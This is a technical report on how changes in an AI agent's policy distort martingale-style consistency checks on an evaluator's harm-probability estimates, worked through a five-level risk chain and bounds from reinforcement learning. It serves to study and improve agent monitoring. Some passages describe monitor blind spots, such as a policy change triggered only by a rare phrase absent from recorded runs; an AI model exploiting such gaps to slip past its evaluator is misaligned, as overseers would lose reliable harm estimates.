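# How changes in an agent's policy confound consistency checks on harm estimates

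## Harm probabilities and the check on successive estimates

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as opening files, running code or sending messages. Developers who let an agent act with little supervision often have an *evaluator* monitor it. The evaluator may be another model, a person or a small statistical program, and after each step it can report the probability that the run will end in some defined harm. These estimates are hard to judge by outcomes because serious harms are rare, and because somebody usually stops the run when the evaluator raises the alarm, so nobody sees what would have happened.

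Forecasters also can't immediately score predictions about questions that resolve years from now, but they can test the predictions against each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models sets of logically related questions and scored how far the answers broke the rules of probability. Across the forecasters they tested, those with larger violations tended to be less accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules but was weak for others.

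Harm estimates can be checked by comparing them over time. A *revision* is the change from one estimate to the next. If an evaluator uses all the information it has, the direction of its next revision should not be predictable on average, because the current estimate would already include any predictable change. A *consistency check* tests revisions for this property without waiting for outcomes. This reasoning assumes that the agent's policy stays the same, but policies often change during training or long deployments.

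### The state alone does not fix a probability

Four things have to be in place before "the probability of harm" means anything. The *state*, $s$, is the situation the agent is in: what it has read, which tools it holds, what it has already done. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule, usually random, by which the agent chooses its next action from its history. The *harm event* has to be definite enough for an observer to tell afterwards whether it happened ("customer records reached an outside address"). And there is a *deadline*. The harm probability is then

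$$h^\pi(s) = P_\pi(\text{the harm happens by the deadline} \mid \text{current state } s),$$

where the subscript means that the agent follows $\pi$ from now until the deadline. The time left matters, so the clock counts as part of the state; $h^\pi_k(s)$ is the same quantity with the $k$ remaining steps written out.

Under this definition, the probability of harm depends on the agent's policy as well as the state, even when the state looks dangerous or harmless by itself. Suppose an agent has read a confidential file, has a tool for sending email to any address, and has five steps left. If its policy is never to email outside addresses, the probability of a leak is 0. If its policy is to email the file to an outside address at the next step, the probability is 1. If it sends the file with probability 0.07 at each step, the probability is $1 - 0.93^5$, or about 0.30. The file, the tool and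 the permissions are identical in all three cases, so inspecting them more closely would not show which probability is right.

Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems have long built this into their definitions. They model a system as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. They often call a policy a "scheduler". *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) gives an event a maximal and a minimal probability from each state, taken over all schedulers, and a single probability only under a particular scheduler. For the agent with the email tool, the maximum is 1 and the minimum is 0. An evaluator could report the maximum, since a worst case is useful for some purposes, but almost any agent with email and something confidential to send would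 score 1 from the start.

A language-model agent's next action can depend on everything in its context. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) handles such policies by treating whole histories as the states of the process that the policy produces. Strictly speaking, $s$ is therefore the full record of the run, though practical evaluators work with a summary of it.

### A five-level example

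In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built an evaluator on such a summary. They ran Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment on 40 tasks, from client correspondence to debugging, and recorded 357 runs. After every step they noted the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. Twelve ordered rules turn that combination into one of five risk levels. For instance, access to credentials puts a run at ELEVATED, and sensitive data together with an irreversible network action puts it at VIOLATED. A run never leaves VIOLATED, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

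From 285 training runs, with 2,375 transitions between steps, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often a run at each level moves to each other level at the next step:

| From | SAFE | MILD | ELEVATED | CRITICAL | VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| MILD | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
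| VIOLATED | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

No symbol for a policy appears in the table, but there is one inside every entry. The chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

the probability that the agent picks action $a$ times the probability that $a$ leads to $s'$, added up over actions. The environment supplies the second factor and Claude Sonnet, on that mix of tasks, supplied the first.

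Harm probabilities follow by working backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, $h_0$ is 1 at VIOLATED and 0 everywhere else. With $k$ steps left,

$$h^\pi_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,h^\pi_{k-1}(s').$$

From MILD with one step left this gives 0.13. With two steps left it gives 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 + 0.13 × 1, or 0.235. Carrying on to five steps fills in the rest:

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
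|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.196 | 0.267 |
| MILD | 0.130 | 0.235 | 0.322 | 0.393 | 0.454 |
| ELEVATED or CRITICAL | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.196 | 0.252 | 0.304 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori report a 46.3% probability of MILD within five steps. Rounding the matrix to two decimals would produce a gap of that size.

MILD comes out as more dangerous than CRITICAL because the estimates pool very different tasks. All the research and communication runs ended in a violation, and these runs supply a large share of the MILD steps. Within that category the five-step risk from MILD is 85.1%, while in system administration and debugging it stays below 5% from any level. Earlier levels also matter. A statistical test rejects the assumption that the current level alone determines the chances of the next one, and a model that uses the last three levels predicts the next level correctly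 83.6% of the time, against 75.3% for a model that uses only the current one. The chain is a rough description of agents, but it is a convenient worked example because one can treat it as exactly true and calculate what a perfect evaluator would report.

### Why the next estimate averages to the present one

Let $1_H$ be 1 if the harm happens by the deadline and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{F}_t$ stand for everything the evaluator knows at step $t$. A perfect estimate is the conditional average $h^\pi(s_t) = E_\pi[1_H \mid \mathcal{F}_t]$. The law of iterated expectations holds that if one first averages a quantity given detailed information, and then averages the result given coarser information, one gets the same answer as by averaging with the coarser information straight away. So

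$$E_\pi[h^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = E_\pi\big[\,E_\pi[1_H \mid \mathcal{F}_{t+1}]\,\big|\,\mathcal{F}_t\big] = E_\pi[1_H \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = h^\pi(s_t).$$

This is the *martingale property*: given what the evaluator knows now, the expected next estimate equals the present one.

The middle equality does the work, and it needs the same $\pi$ in both places. The outer average runs over what the agent may do in the coming step, with actions drawn from $\pi$. The inner one is the next estimate, which supposes that the agent follows $\pi$ from then until the deadline. Put a different policy in the inner average and the law no longer applies, which is how a change of policy breaks the property. Many statements of the result drop the subscript. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, keep it. Their theorem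 concerns the probability $r_t$ that a robot will complete its task, and it reads $E_\pi[r_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = r_t$; with failure as the harm, $1 - r_t$ is a harm probability and obeys the same equation. They also point out that $r_t$ equals the value function of $\pi$, the expected future reward under that policy, when the only reward is a 1 for final success and later rewards count in full. Nobody in reinforcement learning would speak of a value function without asking which policy it belongs to. (Wu and colleagues retrain their reward model as the robot's policy improves.)

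The five-level chain shows that an estimate can satisfy the property and still fall at every step of a run. At MILD with five steps left, the estimate is 0.454. One step later it will be 0.393 with probability 0.74 (still MILD), 0.252 with probability 0.13 (ELEVATED), or 1 with probability 0.13 (VIOLATED). These average to 0.454, as the property requires, even though the estimate falls 87% of the time. On a run that stays at MILD to the end, a perfect evaluator reports 0.454, 0.393, 0.322, 0.235, 0.130 and 0. Someone who saw only that run might wrongly conclude that the evaluator was drifting. Rare jumps to 1 balance these falls, but that balance is visible only across many runs.

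A second condition is that information must accumulate from $\mathcal{F}_t$ to $\mathcal{F}_{t+1}$. An evaluator that forgets things can make revisions that were predictable from its own earlier information. A fair check uses only the information the evaluator had. An onlooker who knows, when the evaluator does not, that a run is a communication task can predict that the pooled estimate of 0.454 will tend to rise, because the risk for such tasks is 0.851. That shows the estimate could be better informed, but it does not make the estimate incoherent.

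### Three statistics

Write $p_t$ for the reported estimate at step $t$. If the martingale property holds, then for any weight $w_t$ that depends only on information available at step $t$,

$$E[w_t\,(p_{t+1} - p_t)] = 0.$$

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) explains that tests of the property differ in the weight they use. Three of these tests matter most for harm estimates.

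| Statistic | Weight on a revision (up to scale) | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mean revision | 1 | Positive: estimates start too low. Negative: too high |
| Slope of revisions on the prior estimate | $p_t$ minus its average | Positive: entrenchment. Negative: over-reaction |
| Excess movement | $1 - 2p_t$ | Negative: entrenchment. Positive: over-reaction |

The mean revision is the average of $p_{t+1} - p_t$ over steps and runs. It detects a general drift but not errors that cancel, such as when high estimates keep rising while low ones keep falling.

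*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an earlier belief predicts how it will be revised. It fits the line $\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$, where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier belief and $\Delta b$ is the revision, and uses the fitted $\beta_1$ as the score. A slope of 0.1 means that beliefs that started at 0.8 move 0.06 further upward, on average, than beliefs that started at 0.2. He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as entrenchment, in which the reasoner drifts further towards what it already leaned to. They used a judge model to extract beliefs from language models' step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions, contested opinions and paper reviews, and found positive slopes in 51 of 54 settings. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. Where they could compare predictions with the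 truth, larger scores tended to go with worse predictions, although paper reviews on their own did not show this link.

Excess movement comes from a different intuition, that someone who keeps changing her mind ought to be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by the squared revision and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half and zero at certainty. Under the martingale property the two balance on average. Excess movement is the difference, and a line of algebra turns it into a weighted revision:

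$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 - \big[p_t(1-p_t) - p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big] = (1-2p_t)(p_{t+1}-p_t).$$

From MILD with five steps left, the expected squared revision is 0.047, which equals the average fall in $p(1-p)$, from 0.248 to 0.201. The squared revisions over all the steps to the deadline should add up, on average, to the initial 0.248. Foster and Stine (2021) use this total to check forecasts of basketball games in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*.

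A positive excess means that estimates tend to move back towards one half. This is usually interpreted as over-reaction, in which the forecaster moves too far on each piece of news and then has to move back. Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction in a large panel of geopolitical forecasters, and nearly equal amounts in sports prediction markets. The test can't detect errors in moves that start at one half, where the weight is zero, so a forecaster who always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass.

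That blind spot matters little for most harm estimates, which are near zero. But at $p = 0.02$ the weight is 0.96, so excess movement nearly equals the mean revision. For an evaluator of a mostly harmless agent, positive excess movement therefore means little more than that the evaluator's estimates rose on average, which is not enough to show that it over-reacted.

Noise can make the last two statistics falsely indicate over-reaction. If each reading of an estimate carries an independent error, a reading that is too high by chance will tend to fall at the next step. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, simulated a perfectly rational agent and added noise to the readings of its beliefs. The uncorrected slope was −0.035 and excess movement was +0.024 per step; after a correction for the noise, neither differed detectably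 from zero. With the corrections, they still found over-reaction in all five language models they tested on choosing experiments, the opposite of what He and colleagues found for models reasoning without new data. Harm estimates sampled from a language model will have this kind of noise, so it is worth correcting for it before interpreting the sign of either statistic.

A clean result also does not show that the estimates are accurate. If an evaluator picks any number at the first step and never revises it, all three statistics are zero as long as the data do not include the outcome. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which trains language models towards the martingale property, states that the property is necessary for Bayesian forecasting but does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

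### Keeping the deadline still

The derivation is about the same event throughout. Foster and Stine stress the same condition for forecasts in general, that the target stays fixed and only the available data change. Evaluators easily break this condition because the most natural number to display is a rolling one, such as the risk over the next five steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor uses a rolling estimate, looking up at each step the probability of a violation within a set number of further steps and intervening if it exceeds a threshold. This is sensible for an alarm but an error for a consistency check, since each new estimate is about a different event.

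The size of the error is easy to compute. At MILD the rolling five-step risk is 0.454. One step later the agent may still be at MILD, where the rolling risk is again 0.454, or at ELEVATED, where it is 0.304, or at VIOLATED, where it is 1. The expected next value is

$$0.74 \times 0.454 + 0.13 \times 0.304 + 0.13 \times 1 = 0.505.$$

So the estimate drifts upward by 0.05 per step, even though the agent, its policy and the matrix are unchanged and every figure is correct. Five steps counted from the next step reach six steps from now, so 0.505 is the six-step risk from MILD. The drift is never downward, because a longer window can't contain less harm. The drift is 0.065 from SAFE and 0.049 from ELEVATED or CRITICAL.

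The mean revision would reveal this drift immediately. Excess movement is only 0.005 at MILD, where the estimate is close to one half, so it would barely reveal the drift there. At SAFE it is 0.030, and an analyst who followed the usual interpretation would conclude that a perfect evaluator over-reacts.

Removing the deadline does not help. Every run in this chain eventually reaches VIOLATED, so the harm probability without a deadline is 1 from every level, and there are no revisions to test. This happens because the chain has no level for finished tasks, whereas real agents complete their work and stop, as Dhodapkar and Pishori note. Their longest runs took 25 steps. Adding a sixth level for finished tasks and setting a deadline at step 25 of the run would give an evaluator a fixed target, with fewer steps remaining as the run goes on.

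## How a policy change enters a revision

Keep the deadline fixed and let the policy change instead. An agent at state $s$ follows $\pi$, and the evaluator reports $h^\pi(s)$. The agent takes one more step under $\pi$ and reaches $s'$. At that moment the developers replace $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$, and the evaluator, which has access to the new policy, reports $h^{\pi'}(s')$. Adding and subtracting $h^\pi(s')$ splits the revision in two:

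$$h^{\pi'}(s') - h^\pi(s) = \underbrace{h^\pi(s') - h^\pi(s)}_{\text{news part}} + \underbrace{h^{\pi'}(s') - h^\pi(s')}_{\text{policy part}}.$$

The *news part* is the revision the evaluator would have made if the policy had not changed. It averages to zero by the martingale property, because the agent followed $\pi$ during the step. The *policy part* compares two policies at the same state and need not average to zero. The expected revision therefore equals the expected policy part, and anyone who knows that the new policy is safer can predict its sign.

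### A change that halves one risk

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's five-level chain, an agent at MILD goes straight to VIOLATED with probability 0.13 at each step. Suppose the new policy halves this to 0.065, perhaps because the agent now asks for permission before half of the messages that would have caused a violation. In those cases it stays at MILD, so the chance of staying there rises from 0.74 to 0.805. Nothing else in the matrix changes. Working backwards from the deadline, as before, gives the new harm probabilities:

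| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILD, old policy | 0.130 | 0.235 | 0.322 | 0.393 | 0.454 |
| MILD, new policy | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.184 | 0.239 | 0.290 |
| SAFE, old policy | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.196 | 0.267 |
| SAFE, new policy | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.180 |

The probabilities at ELEVATED and CRITICAL stay the same, because an agent at those levels never returns to MILD.

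Take a run at MILD with five steps left, where the evaluator reports 0.454. The agent takes a step under the old policy, and then the developers install the new one. If the run is still at MILD, the next estimate is 0.239. Of the fall of 0.215, the uneventful step accounts for 0.060 and the new policy for 0.155. The other possible next levels have no policy part:

| Next level | Probability | News part | Policy part | Revision |
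|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILD | 0.74 | −0.060 | −0.155 | −0.215 |
| ELEVATED | 0.13 | −0.202 | 0 | −0.202 |
| VIOLATED | 0.13 | +0.546 | 0 | +0.546 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.114 | −0.114 |

Both estimates are exact. The first is the harm probability for an agent that keeps the old policy for five steps, and the second is the harm probability for an agent that follows the new one for four. But an analyst who averaged the revisions over many such runs would get −0.114 and, on the usual reading, conclude that the evaluator's initial estimates were too high.

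To get a news part with mean zero, an analyst has to measure it under the policy that took the step. One could also change the policy first, at $s$, and then measure the news under $\pi'$. For the run that stays at MILD, this gives a policy part of −0.164 and a news part of −0.051, with the same total. But if the old policy took the step, news measured this way averages +0.049, because violations occur twice as often as they would under $\pi'$.

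Changing the model does not always make the policy part of a revision large. Dhodapkar and Pishori also ran Claude Haiku on half of their tasks and compared it with Claude Sonnet on the same ones. The chance of going from MILD to VIOLATED was 11.6% for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet. The 19 Haiku runs were too few for a firm comparison, but the result fits their suggestion that the tasks and tools affect the risk more than the model does.

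### The difference between two policies, step by step

The policy part is the difference between two harm probabilities at one state. A standard identity from reinforcement learning breaks this difference down into the separate choices that cause it. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the identity for discounted rewards over an unlimited future in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* sets the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise, and the proof for harm probabilities is short.

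Start at $s_0$ with $k$ steps left and let the agent follow $\pi'$ through the states $s_1, \dots, s_k$. At the deadline both policies' harm probabilities agree, since the harm has either happened or not. So $h^{\pi'}_k(s_0)$ is the average of $h^\pi_0(s_k)$ over runs of $\pi'$, and one can write the distance from $h^\pi_k(s_0)$ to that average as a sum of single-step changes:

$$h^{\pi'}_k(s_0) - h^\pi_k(s_0) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} E_{\pi'}\big[h^\pi_{k-j-1}(s_{j+1}) - h^\pi_{k-j}(s_j)\big].$$

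Everything between the first and last terms cancels. To see what each remaining change consists of, define

$$Q^\pi_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h^\pi_{k-1}(s'), \qquad A^\pi_k(s,a) = Q^\pi_k(s,a) - h^\pi_k(s).$$

$Q^\pi_k(s,a)$ is the probability of harm if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the old policy afterwards. (A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of this quantity.) $A^\pi_k(s,a)$, the *advantage*, is the amount by which that one action raises the probability of harm above what the old policy would have given. The name comes from work on rewards, where a positive advantage is good. Here it is bad. With these definitions the identity becomes

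$$h^{\pi'}_k(s_0) - h^\pi_k(s_0) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} E_{\pi'}\big[A^\pi_{k-j}(s_j,a_j)\big].$$

The sum runs over the remaining steps. The average is over the states and actions that the *new* policy produces, while the advantage measures each action by what would follow under the *old* policy.

In the example, the two policies differ only at MILD, where the new policy shifts 0.065 of probability from certain harm to staying at MILD. With four steps left, staying means a harm probability of 0.322 under the old policy, so the average advantage is −0.065 × (1 − 0.322), or −0.044. With three, two and one steps left, it is −0.050, −0.057 and −0.065. Each advantage counts only if the run is still at MILD, which has probability 1, 0.805, 0.648 and 0.522 under the new policy. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives −0.044, −0.040, −0.037 and −0.034, which add up to the policy part of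 −0.155.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning already apply the identity to failures. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated driver alongside an expert policy that takes over when the learner chooses an action the expert would be unlikely to take. They replaced the reward with an indicator of unsafe states and used the identity to compare the expert alone with the learner and expert together. They measured a discounted count of failures, which can exceed 1 if a run continues after a failure. This report records harm only once per run, so its measure remains a probability.

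### How large the policy part can be

An analyst who knows how much the two policies' choices differ can limit the policy part without knowing any harm probabilities. The *total-variation distance* between two policies at a state is

$$\mathrm{TV}(s) = \tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big|,$$

the amount of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. The old policy's own advantages average to zero, so, as Kakade and Langford note, the new policy's average advantage at $s$ equals

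$$\sum_a \big(\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Because $Q^\pi$ lies between 0 and 1, moving an amount $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ of probability from the most harmful action to the least harmful one changes this sum by at most $\mathrm{TV}(s)$. Adding up the steps gives

$$\big|h^{\pi'}_k(s) - h^\pi_k(s)\big| \le k \cdot \max_{s}\,\mathrm{TV}(s),$$

where the maximum covers every state the agent might reach. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several turns, takes the same step for rewards and has an extra factor of 2. The factor disappears for probabilities because one can subtract one half from $Q^\pi$ without changing the sum.

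Treating the level reached as the action gives a distance of 0.065 at MILD. With four steps left, the bound is therefore 0.26, while the true policy part is 0.155. The bound is closer to the true value for the agent with the confidential file. Replacing a policy that never sends the file with one that sends it with probability 0.07 at each of five steps raises the harm probability by 0.30, and the bound is 0.35.

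The bound is useless for long runs. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and analysts usually compare two models token by token. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a response of 4,096 tokens in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies never exceeds 0.0001 at any token. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the old policy's probability to the new one's, with tokens drawn from the old policy. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, then allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.007 per token. Multiplying by 4,096 tokens gives a bound of about 29, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

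Comparing whole runs works much better. Harm is an event in the remaining run, so its probability can't differ between the two policies by more than the total-variation distance between their distributions over remaining runs. Pinsker's inequality also bounds this distance using the divergence between those distributions, which is the sum of the per-token divergences averaged over the old policy's runs. The environment adds nothing to the sum because it responds to both policies the same way. Even if all 4,096 tokens diverge by the full 0.0001, the sum is 0.41 and the bound is 0.45. In Li and colleagues' numerical example, most tokens diverge by far less, the sum is 0.01, and the harm probability can change by at most 0.07.

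A single context that the agent almost never meets can raise the bound to $k$, because the maximum distance is 1 if the policies disagree completely there. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance averaged along runs in one of its bounds, and finds that bound tighter for long responses. We can do the same here. Exchanging the two policies in the identity shows that the policy part is at most the sum of the average distances along runs of the *old* policy, which the analyst has probably recorded already. For the example, this gives 0.175 instead of 0.26. But the recorded runs may not contain the rare context. If the new policy differs only when a document contains a certain phrase, and no recorded document did, the measured average is zero, while the policy part in a run with that phrase could be close to 1.

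For rare harms, even a correct and fairly tight bound may be too wide to use. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold increase that moves very little probability. If the probability of sending the confidential file rose by the same amount at each step, the harm probability over five steps would rise from 0.0005 to 0.049, just inside the bound of 0.0495. An evaluator that reports 0.0005 could therefore be wrong by a factor of 98 after a change that looks negligible in total variation. The bound can also be far too loose. If no single action can alter the harm probability by more than 0.02, the policy part is at most a fiftieth of the bound. But to use that fact, the analyst has to trust estimates of $Q^\pi$, which are usually what the check is meant to test.

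#### A similar bound on a different quantity

Papers on training often give much larger figures because they bound a different quantity, the error of an approximation. "Trust region" training methods limit how far each update moves the policy, so that data from the old policy remain a good guide to the new one. They approximate the identity by averaging the advantages over states that the old policy visits. In the example, this gives −0.138 instead of −0.155. The classical bound on the error grows with the square of the run's length, because a changed choice also changes which states come later. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their best alternative, which requires some further assumptions about the divergence, still gives 4.1.

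*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) obtains the same quadratic growth. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows less divergence at early tokens because changes there affect more of the later tokens and so contribute most to the error.

Guarantees about failure can have the same weakness. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) limit the divergence $\delta$ between successive policies and prove an upper bound on the new policy's failure probability. The bound includes a term $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the change of policy, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average advantage at any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, so it stays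 below 0.1 only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.00007. In simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, which is better evidence for it than the bound is.

### Two tests that disagree

The news part averages to zero at every state, so it drops out of any check whose weight depends only on what the evaluator already knew. What remains is the average policy part, multiplied by the weight. For the example, with five steps left and the new policy arriving after the next step, the results by starting level are:

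| Level | Estimate | Mean revision | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.267 | −0.087 | −0.040 |
| MILD | 0.454 | −0.114 | −0.011 |
| ELEVATED | 0.304 | 0 | 0 |

One-step excess movement equals the revision times $1-2p$, where $p$ is the estimate before the revision. When $p$ is below one half, a safer policy lowers the estimate and so makes excess movement negative. Analysts usually read negative excess movement as entrenchment, meaning that the forecaster has grown more certain without moving enough to justify it. When $p$ is above one half, a safer policy makes excess movement positive. The effect is small at MILD because the estimate there, 0.454, is close to one half.

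The slope test reports the opposite fault. Over equal numbers of runs from the three levels, the slope of the revisions on the earlier estimates is −0.33, which is a sign of over-reaction. The reason is easiest to see when the new policy multiplies every harm probability by the same factor $c$. An estimate $p$ then has an expected next value of $cp$, and

$$E[\text{revision} \mid p] = (c-1)\,p.$$

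This is a straight line with slope $c-1$. If the new policy halves all the risks, the slope is −0.5: high estimates fall further than low ones, just as they would if the evaluator had over-reacted earlier and was now taking it back. For the same revisions, excess movement is $(1-2p)(c-1)p$, which is negative for every $p$ below one half. (The scaling can't apply once the harm has happened. If $q$ is the probability that it happens in the coming step, the exact expected revision is $(c-1)(p-q)$, so the slope is $c-1$ only when $q$ is negligible or the same at every estimate.)

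On the usual readings, over-reaction and entrenchment each give the two statistics opposite signs. A safer policy makes both negative, and a more dangerous one that scales up low risks makes both positive. When the signs match, a policy change is therefore a good candidate explanation, but not the only one. An evaluator who corrected estimates that were all too high by the same factor would produce the same signs as a safer policy. Augenblick and Rabin caution that other tests are better than theirs at detecting drift towards one particular outcome, which is the kind of drift a policy change produces.

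The test result also depends on where the policy changed, because few changes scale every risk equally. In the example, the slope without the runs at MILD, for SAFE and ELEVATED alone, is +2.3. The lower of the two estimates falls and the higher does not change, so the test now indicates entrenchment. Only the selection of runs is different, while the policy change and the correct estimates are the same as before.

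In practice, an analyst will pool the step at which the policy changed with many ordinary ones. If one revision in 25 spans a halving of all the risks, and the estimates are otherwise equally spread, the pooled slope is about −0.02, compared with −0.5 for the revisions that span the change. Entrenchment, which He and colleagues found in language models' forecasts, gives a positive slope, so the negative slope from a change to a safer policy would hide part of it.

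### A jump or a drift

Suppose the developers install the new policy before the first of the five steps instead of after it. If the evaluator learns of the change immediately, it lowers its estimate at MILD from 0.454 to 0.290 before the agent acts. After this jump of −0.164, its revisions again average to zero, because the estimate is based on the same policy the agent follows.

A *stale estimate* is one that the evaluator still computes for the old policy. It stays at 0.454, and after one step under the new policy its expected value is

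$$0.805 \times 0.393 + 0.13 \times 0.252 + 0.065 \times 1 = 0.415.$$

The expected revision is −0.039, and the drift continues until the deadline:

| Steps left before the step | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date estimate, after the jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stale estimate, runs still at MILD | −0.039 | −0.044 | −0.050 | −0.057 | −0.065 |
| Stale estimate, all runs | −0.039 | −0.035 | −0.032 | −0.029 | −0.027 |

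The figures for all runs shrink because fewer and fewer runs remain at MILD, the only level where the two policies differ. Before rounding, they add up to −0.164, which equals the jump. This is the performance-difference identity again, since each expected advantage is the expected revision of a stale estimate. The correct evaluator makes the whole revision at once, while the stale one makes it gradually as harm occurs less often than it did under the old policy. An analyst who adds up the revisions from just before the change to the deadline therefore gets −0.164 for both evaluators, and can tell them apart only by the timing of the revisions.

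A stale estimate drifts only in steps taken from states where the agent's behaviour has changed, whereas a correct estimate jumps both at those states and at every state from which the agent could reach them. At SAFE, for example, the new policy behaves exactly like the old one, so a stale estimate has no drift in a step taken from there. A correct estimate at SAFE still jumps from 0.267 to 0.180, because the agent may later reach MILD, where the policy has changed.

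Drift is much harder to see than the jump, which shows in a single run as a large revision with no event to explain it. On a run that stays at MILD, the stale evaluator reports the same falling sequence that a correct evaluator would have reported before the change. The only difference is in how often the estimate rises to 1, which is now 6.5% of steps instead of 13%. With the probabilities above, an analyst would need about 70 steps that start at MILD with five left before the average drift was two standard errors from zero.

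When developers update an evaluator late, its estimates first drift like those of a stale evaluator, then jump when it is refit. If they refit it after two steps, the estimate for a run still at MILD drops from 0.322 to 0.184.

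## Which future policy a harm estimate assumes

Even if developers refit an evaluator after every policy change, each report still assumes that no further change will come. An evaluator that expects one can report several different numbers. It can name one policy and assume that the agent keeps to it. It can average over the policies that the agent may come to follow. Or it can report the lowest or highest harm probability that any available policy would produce. (Central banks face a similar choice when they forecast inflation, which depends on interest rates they have yet to set.)

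Suppose again that a run is at MILD with five steps left. The agent takes one step under the old policy, and the developers may then install the new one, which halves the chance of a direct violation. The evaluator assigns a 50% probability to their installing it.

| Target | First estimate | Average revision if the old policy stays | Average revision if the new policy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
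| Old policy until the deadline | 0.454 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both futures | 0.397 | +0.057 | −0.057 |
| Best case | 0.290 | +0.049 | +0.049 |
| Worst case | 0.454 | 0 | 0 |

All of these estimates are correct, but they make different assumptions about the future policy, and whoever runs a consistency check has to know which assumption the evaluator is making. The average fall of 0.114 calculated earlier occurred because the first estimate assumed the old policy until the deadline and the second assumed the new one.

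### Naming one policy

A *fixed-policy estimate* is $h^\pi(s)$ for one specified policy $\pi$. It has the martingale property at every step where the agent uses $\pi$ to choose its action, whatever the agent does later. The estimate for the old policy therefore begins to drift only once the agent starts acting on the new one.

Monitors that developers fit to recorded runs give fixed-policy estimates even if nobody names the policy. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) fits a Markov chain to such runs, as Dhodapkar and Pishori do, and uses it to calculate the probability that a household agent or a self-driving car will stay safe. These estimates depend on the agent's policy, although the paper calls its monitor policy-agnostic because it needs no knowledge of how the agent selects actions. In the household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the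 next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%, a figure that comes from counting what the recorded agent did.

An insurance scheme for AI agents makes the assumption explicit. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes pricing each action with outside effects, such as a payment or an email, before the agent carries it out. The price, or *toll*, compares the action $a$ with a safe default $a^0$ that the contract specifies. For "send email", the default is "save draft". Either way, a fixed continuation policy $\pi^+$ takes over afterwards. If the loss is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, and the insurer measures risk by the plain average, the toll is

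$$Q^{\pi^+}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^+}(s,a^0).$$

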